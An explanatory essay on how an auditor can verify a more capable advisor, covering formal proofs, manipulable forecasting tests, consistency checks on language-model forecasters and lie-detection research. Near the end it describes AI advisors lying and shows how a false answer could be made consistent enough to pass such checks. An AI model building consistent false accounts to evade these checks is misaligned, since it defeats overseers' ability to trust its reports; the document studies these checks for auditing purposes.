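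Today's chess programs cannot give such a proof, because they choose good moves without having solved the game, and the advisor in an interactive proof has to know the complete solution. The theorem applies only to precisely stated questions, and it limits a single advisor to proving answers to problems in PSPACE, although two advisors who cannot communicate can prove more.

### Machine-checked proofs

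An advisor can also write a complete proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow a fixed rule. A small program checks each step. This check doesn't require insight into the subject, random questions or trust in the author, so an auditor can accept a proof without being able to follow it. In 2026, AI models write such proofs for both mathematics and software.

Someone still has to understand what a proof proves. Suppose a company asks an AI model for a program that sorts a list of names, along with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its proof would be valid, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

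Assumptions need the same attention as the statement, because a proof that starts from contradictory assumptions can reach any conclusion by valid steps. An auditor who relies on the checker therefore still has to read both the statement and the assumptions. They are usually much shorter than the proof, but a mistake in either is hard to notice, and the checker will not find it.

### Passing a forecasting test without knowing anything

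A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, as the Argentina example showed, so auditors often test for calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 25% of the days when they forecast a 25% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance, and so on.

Calibration tests can expose poor forecasters who aren't trying to beat the test. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote psychologist Philip Tetlock's results for political and economic pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

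A calibrated forecaster may know very little. If it rains every second day, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. Forecasts of 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one would be far more useful, even though they are not calibrated.

A forecaster who knows the test can sometimes pass it with confident forecasts that require no knowledge of how the weather works. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple test that compares the average forecast with the share of wet days. To pass it, a forecaster can give a 50% chance of rain on the first day and then predict, with complete certainty, that each day will be like the one before. The total of the forecasts then never differs from the number of wet days by more than one half. After 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share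 of wet days, whatever the weather has been.

A forecaster using this trick would fail a calibration test, because some of the days given a 100% chance of rain would be dry. Any forecaster who follows a fixed rule would also fail if rain fell only on the days when the forecast was below 50%, and on all of them. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

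Checking calibration separately on subsets of days, such as even-numbered days or days after rain, doesn't help the auditor. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can eventually be calibrated on every subset that a computer program could pick out from past results.

### Why the ignorant forecaster passes

These results extend beyond calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. He proved that someone who knows nothing can pass such a test with a probability at least as high as that forecaster's, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

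A test of a single day's forecast shows the difficulty. Suppose the auditor is willing to fail a true expert at most 5% of the time. Then, when it rains, the auditor can fail only forecasts that gave rain a chance of 5% or less. If the auditor also failed forecasts of 10% when it rained, a true expert who said 10% would fail 10% of the time. Likewise, on a dry day the auditor can fail only forecasts of 95% or more. So a forecaster can always pass by saying 50%.

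Forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day won't work in a longer test, since 100 wet days in a row would discredit it. Sandroni's proof uses a game in which Nature chooses the weather and the forecaster wins by passing the test. If Nature had to announce its odds first, the forecaster could repeat them. They would be the true probabilities, so the forecaster would pass the test at least 95% of the time.

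By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game loses nothing by choosing first, provided that one side's gain is the other's loss and both can choose at random. Because the auditor has promised to pass true experts whatever Nature's odds are, the forecaster must have a random strategy, chosen without knowing those odds, that passes at least 95% of the time whatever the weather turns out to be.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests without a deadline, in which the auditor can collect data forever and fail the forecaster at any point. Shmaya (2008) extended it further, to tests that need not fail anyone in finite time. The minimax theorem holds only under technical conditions, and much of these later papers deals with cases where it was unclear whether those conditions held.

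The result assumes that the test is unlikely to fail a true expert and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. It also assumes that the forecaster has unlimited computing power and knows the test, or knows the odds of each test if the auditor chooses one at random. Finally, it assumes that the auditor has no prior knowledge of how the weather behaves.

Threatening to punish failure doesn't help either. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a contract that pays a forecaster at the start and imposes a penalty if the test later rejects the forecasts. An uninformed forecaster will accept any such contract that an informed one would always accept, even if the uninformed one is so pessimistic that he considers only the worst possible weather. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) examines whether a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes could be acceptable to every informed forecaster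 but not to an uninformed one, and gives a positive result for experts who can acquire further information.

### Asking for the whole theory

An auditor can get more information from a forecaster by asking about things that may never happen. Someone who forecasts one day at a time never has to say how likely rain would have been on Wednesday if Tuesday had been dry instead of wet. A complete theory specifies every such probability in advance.

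Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, require the forecaster to state a complete theory before the first outcome. Their test assigns each theory a set of outcome sequences, and the forecaster fails if the actual sequence falls outside that set. The set has a probability of 1 if the theory is true, but is small in a topological sense. An ignorant forecaster who chooses a theory at random is certain to fail on many sequences, whatever random method they use. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed a test that doesn't need this assumption.

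Neither test is ready for use. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that an ignorant forecaster can possibly fail whatever the forecaster does, not that failure is likely. Foster and Vohra say that a version that can reject forecasters in finite time might take extremely long to do so. Still, the results give auditors a good reason to ask for conditional predictions as well as daily ones.

Auditors who know something about the subject can also assume that the process belongs to a limited class and reject any theory outside it. One such test, by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues, requires the forecaster to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies precisely. An ignorant forecaster cannot pass it, but the auditor risks rejecting a true theory outside the class.

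### Limits on the forecaster's computing power

The minimax argument shows that a successful strategy exists, but not that anybody could carry it out. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a very hard problem. They treat the outcomes as a string of 0s and 1s, which could happen to spell out a number followed by its prime factors. The test fails a forecaster only if this happens and the forecaster gave those factors too low a probability, given the number. A true expert will rarely fail, because events that a true expert considers unlikely rarely happen.

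To pass the first test, an ignorant forecaster must give substantial probability to the correct factors of every number, because any number could come up. Anyone could then factor a number by sampling repeatedly from the forecasts. No efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer is known, and many cryptographic systems depend on factoring being hard. In a second test, the outcomes encode the messages of an interactive proof, and an ignorant forecaster who could pass it could also solve any problem in PSPACE.

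Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem may have little relevance to practical forecasting methods. That seems too optimistic for an auditor, because an ignorant forecaster risks failing their tests only if Nature can produce sequences that encode solutions to hard problems, and rainfall presumably doesn't. The tests also rely on the forecaster having limited computing power. Writing later with Foster, Vohra advises scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Auditors who depend on a more capable advisor are often in that situation.

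### Comparing two forecasters

A second forecaster can change the result. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed can say 50% every day. It rains on half of all days with no pattern, so these forecasts are exactly right when taken alone, and a test that passes true experts has to pass them. Now add an expert who knows how the coin landed. On the days when the expert says 90% and the other forecaster says 50%, it rains 90% of the time.

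Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why testing one forecaster differs from comparing two. With one forecaster, any lottery that Nature holds over different probabilities is equivalent to a single set of probabilities, which an ignorant forecaster could report. If a second forecaster knows how the lottery came out, the ignorant one can no longer rely on reporting that single set.

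The test compares the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 40% chance every day, another gives it 30%, and the true chance is 40%. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 4/3, and each dry day multiplies them by 6/7. After 100 days, 40 of them wet, the outcomes are about 10 times as likely under the first set of forecasts. After 300 days with the same proportion of wet days, they are almost 900 times as likely.

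In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) extend the calibration test instead. They look at all the periods in which, for example, one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement continues, at least one forecaster must fail. A true expert passes this cross-calibration test with probability 1, whatever the others do. If a false expert is tested beside a true one, the false expert fails with probability 1 for all but a topologically small set of possible truths.

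These tests work best when one of the forecasters is an expert. If none is, the likelihood comparison will still favour one, who may be only slightly less wrong than the rest. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that almost never passes two ignorant forecasters at once, but it also fails some true experts. Like the no-knowledge alarm, both kinds of comparison work only when the forecasters disagree.

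### Which claims an auditor can check

Whether an auditor can get a guarantee depends mainly on whether the information they have determines the right answer. The tables A and B determine their product, so an auditor who has both can calculate a small part of the right answer without the advisor. Nothing the auditor has determines next week's weather, so a forecasting test has to allow for every possible truth, which makes it possible for a forecaster who knows nothing to pass.

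A single false statement also has wider effects in the mathematical checks than in the forecasting tests. One wrong entry among the million in C makes at least half of all random lists fail, and one false total in the sum-check protocol leads to a false claim in almost every later round. A single made-up forecast affects the record of only one day. In the mathematical checks, the advisor also has to commit to an answer before the auditor picks a random question. Unless the auditor has demanded a complete theory, a forecaster commits to one day at a time and can use each outcome to repair the record.

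Many expert claims depend both on calculations that an auditor can check and on facts that calculations can't confirm. Suppose an engineer reports that a bridge will safely carry 40-tonne lorries. The forces in the beams follow from the design and the loads, so an auditor can check them by putting the engineer's figures back into the equations. The strength of the steel the builders used doesn't follow from any equation in the report, so every calculation could be correct even if the engineer lied about the steel.

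## Comparing one advisor's answers to related questions

Software testers have a version of the auditor's problem. They need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a test oracle, but a complicated simulation may have no practical oracle because nobody knows what the output should be. The method testers developed for such programs now works on AI models, and researchers have used it to find mistakes in chess programs, forecasts and legal decisions.

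### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that the program hasn't missed a shorter route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the lengths. The tester can also pick a point on the reported route and run the program separately for each part, since the two lengths must add up to the length of the whole route. In one example, either check exposes the fault in a faulty program.

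Program checkers such as Blum and Kannan's stop once they have accepted or rejected an answer. Chen and colleagues instead keep testing after an answer looks right. They assume the program still contains a fault and choose follow-up questions that would expose the faults most common in that kind of program.

The relation between the answers can be an equation or an inequality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of each. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), someone who doesn't know the sine of 12 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 12 and π − 12. Similarly, a search engine should not find more pages for two keywords than for the first one alone. Google passed this check, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing".

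### Four steps for an AI advisor

Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to find. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated most of the procedure.

The auditor starts with a base question, such as whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028. A language model then writes related questions. For example, it might take a second base question, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by the same date, and write a third asking whether both will happen. The auditor puts each question to the advisor separately and measures how far the answers depart from the rule that connects them.

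The second step can go wrong in two ways. The generated questions may not have the intended relation, so Paleka and colleagues used another language model call to reject faulty sets. The combination may also be absurd, like asking about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, so they had a model score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check.

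The third step matters because an advisor who remembered earlier answers could make the next one fit, as in the linearity test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models in separate sessions and within one chat, and treats consistency within one chat as the weaker result. Consistency across independent sessions is evidence that the answers come from a single set of probabilities.

### Chess, bail and forecasts in 2023

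Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that rates positions from −1 (an expected loss) to 1 (an expected win). Only pawns and castling depend on direction, so rotating or reflecting a position without them should not change its rating. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied several rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference between Leela's ratings. The difference exceeded 0.1 in 6.1% of positions and exceeded 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

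A second check took 400,000 positions from a database of games and gave White's position to Black and Black's to White. The ratings differed by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of cases. The first check was harsher, since it used artificial positions and counted the worst of several comparisons. Still, changing the orientation altered a player's estimated winning chances by up to 69%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

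Because random sampling is slow to find rare mistakes, Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which gradually alters positions to make the inconsistency larger. Against a version of Leela that searched more deeply, the share of positions with differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% in three runs, while the share with differences above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%. The genetic algorithm was therefore better than random sampling at finding severe mistakes, but not at finding mistakes in general.

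Knowing what the advisor relies on also helps an auditor find inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict, but rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts.

One bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, the researchers made ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

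The forecasts were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs, which ask for the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't. On Bayes' rule, which requires

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

the figure was 58.8%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of 0.04 is enough for a strong violation there, while a negation pair has to miss 100% by 20 percentage points. The comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo avoids this problem. The newer model cut strong negation violations from 52.6% to 10.9%, but strong Bayes violations only from 68.6% to 58.8%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks could go on exposing mistakes after models have learned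 to pass simple ones.

### Inconsistency as guaranteed profit

Fluri and colleagues invented a separate score for each rule, which makes it hard to say whether a model is worse at negation or at Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues measured every violation in the same unit: the profit a trader could make by betting at the forecaster's odds, whatever the outcome.

One consistency check treats the forecaster as a market maker that offers to trade at prices equal to its probabilities. A trader can move a price from p₀ to p. If the event happens, the trader earns ln p − ln p₀, where ln is the natural logarithm. If it doesn't, the trader earns ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀). Either amount can be negative.

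Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of a and no rain a probability of b. The trader moves the price of rain to p and the price of no rain to 1 − p, so that the two add up to 1. The trader's total profit is

if it rains: 2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b)

if it stays dry: 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second. The trader can therefore guarantee the most by choosing the p that makes them equal, which gives

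p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

Putting this p back into either line gives the guaranteed profit V.

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If the forecaster says 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. If it says 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the bracket is √0.20 + √0.30, or about 0.995, so V is about 0.01. In a market that pays a dollar per unit of score, the trader moves the price of rain to about 0.45 and earns about one cent whether or not it rains.

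The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1, where a difference of a few percentage points can mean that an event is ten times as likely.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets.

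### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested ten checks on two sets of questions whose outcomes they knew. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other was written by software from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with more violations tended to make worse forecasts.

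| Check | What must hold | Does always answering 50% pass? | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
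| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

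The conditional check's correlation on market questions was 0.92, but this may be partly due to luck, because it is the highest of many correlations calculated from fewer than 15 forecasters. It was still fairly high on the news questions, at 0.71. The negation check's correlation fell from 0.60 on market questions to −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters with more negation violations tended to be slightly more accurate.

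A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The three checks this forecaster fails also have the highest correlations on the news questions. This may be a coincidence, but either way an auditor should prefer checks that an uninformative answer cannot pass.

Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so general ability could explain part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. For comparison, they correlated the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, with their Brier scores, and found 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined score from the ten consistency checks, measured by guaranteed profit, had only slightly higher correlations, at 0.62 and 0.49.

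### Repairing inconsistent answers

If inconsistent forecasters are inaccurate, making them more consistent might improve their accuracy. Fluri and colleagues tried the simplest method, telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and strong Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The Bayes increase was only five more failures in 51 tests, so it may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that GPT-4 had become more consistent in general.

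Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a base model a question and a related one, then replaces the first answer with the imaginary trader's corrected price. It can repeat this correction on its own output, up to four times in their experiments. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, four rounds of negation repair cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004. But the average violation over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

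Other versions did better. Repairing forecasts with the expected-evidence check also reduced violations of the other checks and slightly improved the Brier score, to 0.173 after four rounds. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairing forecasts to satisfy one check does not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

Correcting inconsistent forecasts can worsen the answer to the original question, even though the trader's profit is guaranteed. When the forecaster says 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the corrected prices of 0.45 and 0.55 score better as a pair, whatever the weather. But if it rains, an auditor who wants to know about rain is worse off, because that answer has moved from 0.5 to 0.45. The gain comes from the other question, where the probability of no rain has fallen from 0.6 to 0.55.

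A repaired forecaster can also remain inconsistent. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question. ArbitrageForecaster corrects the first answer to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third. The first two answers still differ by about 0.1, as they did before the correction.

A later repair worked better because it used the reasoning behind each forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a group of related forecasts from GPT-5.1, with the reasoning for each, and revise them all. On new questions, violations fell by 82% to 90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. When two forecasts conflict, the model can't tell from the probabilities alone which to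 change, but the reasoning may show that one relied on better evidence.

Yuan and colleagues also rewarded their model for accuracy on past questions, so its better forecasts did not come from consistency alone. Their other experiments show that removing every consistency violation can make forecasts either more or less accurate. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking an untrained language model to reconcile the same forecasts made it 4.0% worse. Yuan and colleagues measured consistency only on the kinds of rule they had trained on, so it is unknown whether their method would help on held-out checks.

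Training a model to forecast can also make its answers more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained to forecast and then tested with Paleka and colleagues' checks. Its violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but it did worse on the negation check.

### How consistent current models are

By 2026 the best models had become very consistent on questions where the prompt contained all the evidence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models with a version of the expected-evidence check. In one question, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's record. The correct probability that the plant will close is 30.7%. One source, the Gazette, has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The probability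 of closure is 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, and the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each case, is 30.7%.

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each probability in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The table gives the average gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives each model's rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer.

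| Model | Average gap | Correlation between gap and error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

For the two most consistent models, the average gap was below two percentage points. All seven models nearly always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, and Grok 4.7 used about 7,200.

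The correlations in the last column partly address the worry about general ability, because each is calculated within a single model. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. Some of this difference is unavoidable, as Potash notes, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Hard questions might also cause both gaps and errors. Neither point matters much to an auditor who wants to know which answers to distrust. It is harder to know which answer to believe instead, because the direct answer was usually the worse one when Gemini's answers conflicted, while the implied answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

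Forecasts about real events are less consistent. Before the repair, the GPT-5.1 forecasts that Yuan and colleagues collected had an average squared error of 0.047 on negation pairs, which corresponds to the two probabilities adding up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. GPT-5.1 is older than the models Potash tested, but the set-up probably matters too. The forecaster searched the news separately for each question, so it could find different evidence when asked about an event than when asked about its opposite.

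Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination, 14 in all. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee from all 14 answers together, rather than testing one rule at a time. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. A bettor who backed the separate ranges and bet against the combined one would make about 1.1 cents per dollar.

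The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by guaranteed profit (rank correlation 0.91). A model's consistency also depended on the prompt, and adding irrelevant details could increase its inconsistency tenfold.

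The measured inconsistency also depends on how the auditor obtains the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and found an average negation violation of 0.293 when the probability was taken from the model's first output token, but 0.122 when the model was asked to state a number. Jev, a system designed to output probabilities for decisions, scored 0.064. An auditor who compared one model's stated numbers with another's token probabilities might therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between the models.

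### From errors to lies

These studies all measured error, and none compared honest models with models that had an incentive to lie, so they don't show how often consistency checks detect lies. Andrews and Sarkar add that a model's stated probabilities may not correspond to its beliefs in any meaningful sense.

The results would carry over to lying only if a lie caused a larger inconsistency than honest mistakes and random variation do. Suppose an AI advisor believes that a company has a 30% chance of defaulting on its loans but tells a client 5%. It answers other questions honestly, giving a 40% chance of a recession, a 60% chance of default if there is one, and a 10% chance of default if there isn't. These answers imply a 30% chance of default, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. The gap between 5% and 30% is 2.1 in log-odds, several times the average gap for any model in Potash's test.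 But if the advisor had said 25%, the gap would be only 0.25. Three of the seven models had a larger average gap than that, even though they had no known reason to lie.

These checks catch a false answer only if the advisor leaves some of the related answers unchanged. If it says 5% for default and 70% for repayment, the negation check exposes the inconsistency, with a guaranteed profit of 0.13. If it says 95% for repayment, it passes. To pass the expected-evidence check as well, it could lower the chance of default to 11% in a recession and 1% otherwise, which gives 5% overall. Asking each question in a fresh session prevents the advisor from looking up its earlier answers, but it can still work out the same false account each time. However, the recession figure is a more specific claim, which the auditor can compare with how many similar companies defaulted in past recessions.

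## Follow-up questions and cross-examination

An advisor who has prepared a consistent false account may still face a question that the account doesn't cover. Police officers and lawyers have long relied on such questions, and researchers now put them to AI models.

### How consistent liars are

Experiments with adults mostly don't support the theory that honest people tell the same story every time, though lawyers often rely on it when they point out contradictions to discredit a witness. In 2002 Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall showed people a staged violent incident and interviewed them three times over 11 days. Half told the truth, and half lied to protect the attackers. The researchers found no direct contradictions in any of the statements they analysed, honest or dishonest.

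Granhag and Strömwall's explanation is that liars repeat the same story because they know a contradiction would be dangerous, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and may recall different details. In another of their experiments, 11-year-olds described a magic show twice, a week apart. The children who had seen the show dropped and added more details in their second account than those who had only imagined it.

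Pairs of liars can also agree with each other more than honest pairs do. In 1994 Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to the zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. When interviewers questioned everyone separately, consistent details were about twice as common among the liars. A later experiment with children aged 8 to 10 found the opposite, possibly because young children are less aware that their stories need to match.

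How much rehearsal helps liars stay consistent depends on the type of interview. When Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues used automated questioning, the odds of a consistent answer were ten times as high for truth-tellers as for unprepared liars, and eight times as high as for rehearsed liars. In ordinary face-to-face interviews, the difference between truth-tellers and liars usually disappears. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, lying groups are often as consistent as honest ones because they have planned together what to say.

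### Questions the liar did not expect

Planning works only if the liars guess which questions are coming. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Outsmarting the Liars* with an alibi about a lunch, using a set-up described in *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2010). An experimenter took 20 pairs of students to a restaurant, where they ate together. Another 20 pairs took two £5 notes from a purse and had to claim they had been at such a lunch. Some pairs had ten minutes to prepare, and others had a week. An interviewer then questioned the students one at a time, and each student was promised £10 if the interviewer believed them.

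Of the 40 liars, 26 said they had agreed on a strategy with their partner, compared with 12 of the 40 truth-tellers. Eight liars had discussed what they ate and drank, but only three had discussed the location and where they sat. Most of the truth-tellers who didn't prepare thought it was unnecessary.

The interviewer began with questions anyone would expect, such as what the students did in the restaurant. She then asked unexpected questions about where the closest diners were sitting and who finished eating first, and had each student draw the layout. In a later review, also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues report that comparing the partners' answers to the expected questions identified liars no better than chance, while comparing their answers to the unexpected ones classified up to 80% of pairs correctly.

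The law firm Bennett and Bennett (2009) gives the separate rates on its blog. The spatial questions identified 80% of the liars but only 60% of the truth-tellers. The drawings identified 75% of the liars and 80% of the truth-tellers, so their false positive rate was 20%. These rates are rough, because each group had only 20 pairs and a single pair changes a rate by five percentage points. When liars are rare, most of the pairs flagged could be honest. If 100 of 1,000 pairs were lying, the drawings would flag 75 lying pairs and 180 honest ones.

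An auditor with only one suspect can ask for the same information in two forms. When people described a restaurant and then drew it, the truth-tellers' descriptions and drawings overlapped more than the liars' did. Someone who invents a room may never have decided where the door was, a detail that someone who has seen the room can give in either form. A liar who has been to the restaurant on another day has less trouble. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, found that familiarity with an event seems to help both liars and truth-tellers stay consistent.

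Vrij and colleagues also describe a test for lies about opinions. The interviewer asks someone to argue for a view they claim to hold, and then to play devil's advocate against it. People usually have more to say in support of what they believe, so truth-tellers give a longer answer to the first question. Liars are arguing for their real opinion when they play devil's advocate, and their two answers were about equally long. Comparing the answers correctly classified 75% of truth-tellers and 78% of liars.

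### Do the interviewers notice?

Later studies have been less encouraging. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) had ten interviewers question 120 people about an errand across a university campus that only half of them had run. The interviewers judged 54% correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. They were most accurate, at 65%, when they asked unexpected questions about space and time, but there were only 40 such interviews, so this could also have been luck. When they asked expected questions, they recognised only 20% of the liars.

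The experiment also contradicted the technique's underlying theory that unexpected questions make an interview harder for liars but not for truth-tellers. Both groups found the spatial questions harder than the expected ones, by about the same amount. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* found no sign that liars and truth-tellers differed in how plausibly or in how much detail they described their plans, whether they were answering expected or unexpected questions.

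A broader dispute concerns the "cognitive approach", which uses unexpected questions and other techniques to make lying harder. In a 2017 meta-analysis, *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, Vrij, Fisher and Blank put its accuracy at 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, objected that the 71% average mixed people's judgements with statistical classifications of transcripts. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, the re-analysis found 78% accuracy for the statistical classifications but only 62% for people.

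*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) looked only at people's judgements. Their average accuracy was 60%, or 55% after a correction for unpublished failures. Observers who knew what to look for scored 76%, while those who didn't scored 52%. So the questions seem to produce differences between liars and truth-tellers, but an auditor has to know in advance which answers to compare. Comparing two drawings side by side is much easier than noticing during an interview that an answer lacks detail.

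### Unrelated questions for an AI model

An auditor can return an AI model to the moment just after a statement and ask it a different question, which a police officer can't do with a suspect. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector that works this way. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model gave the right answer when asked normally.

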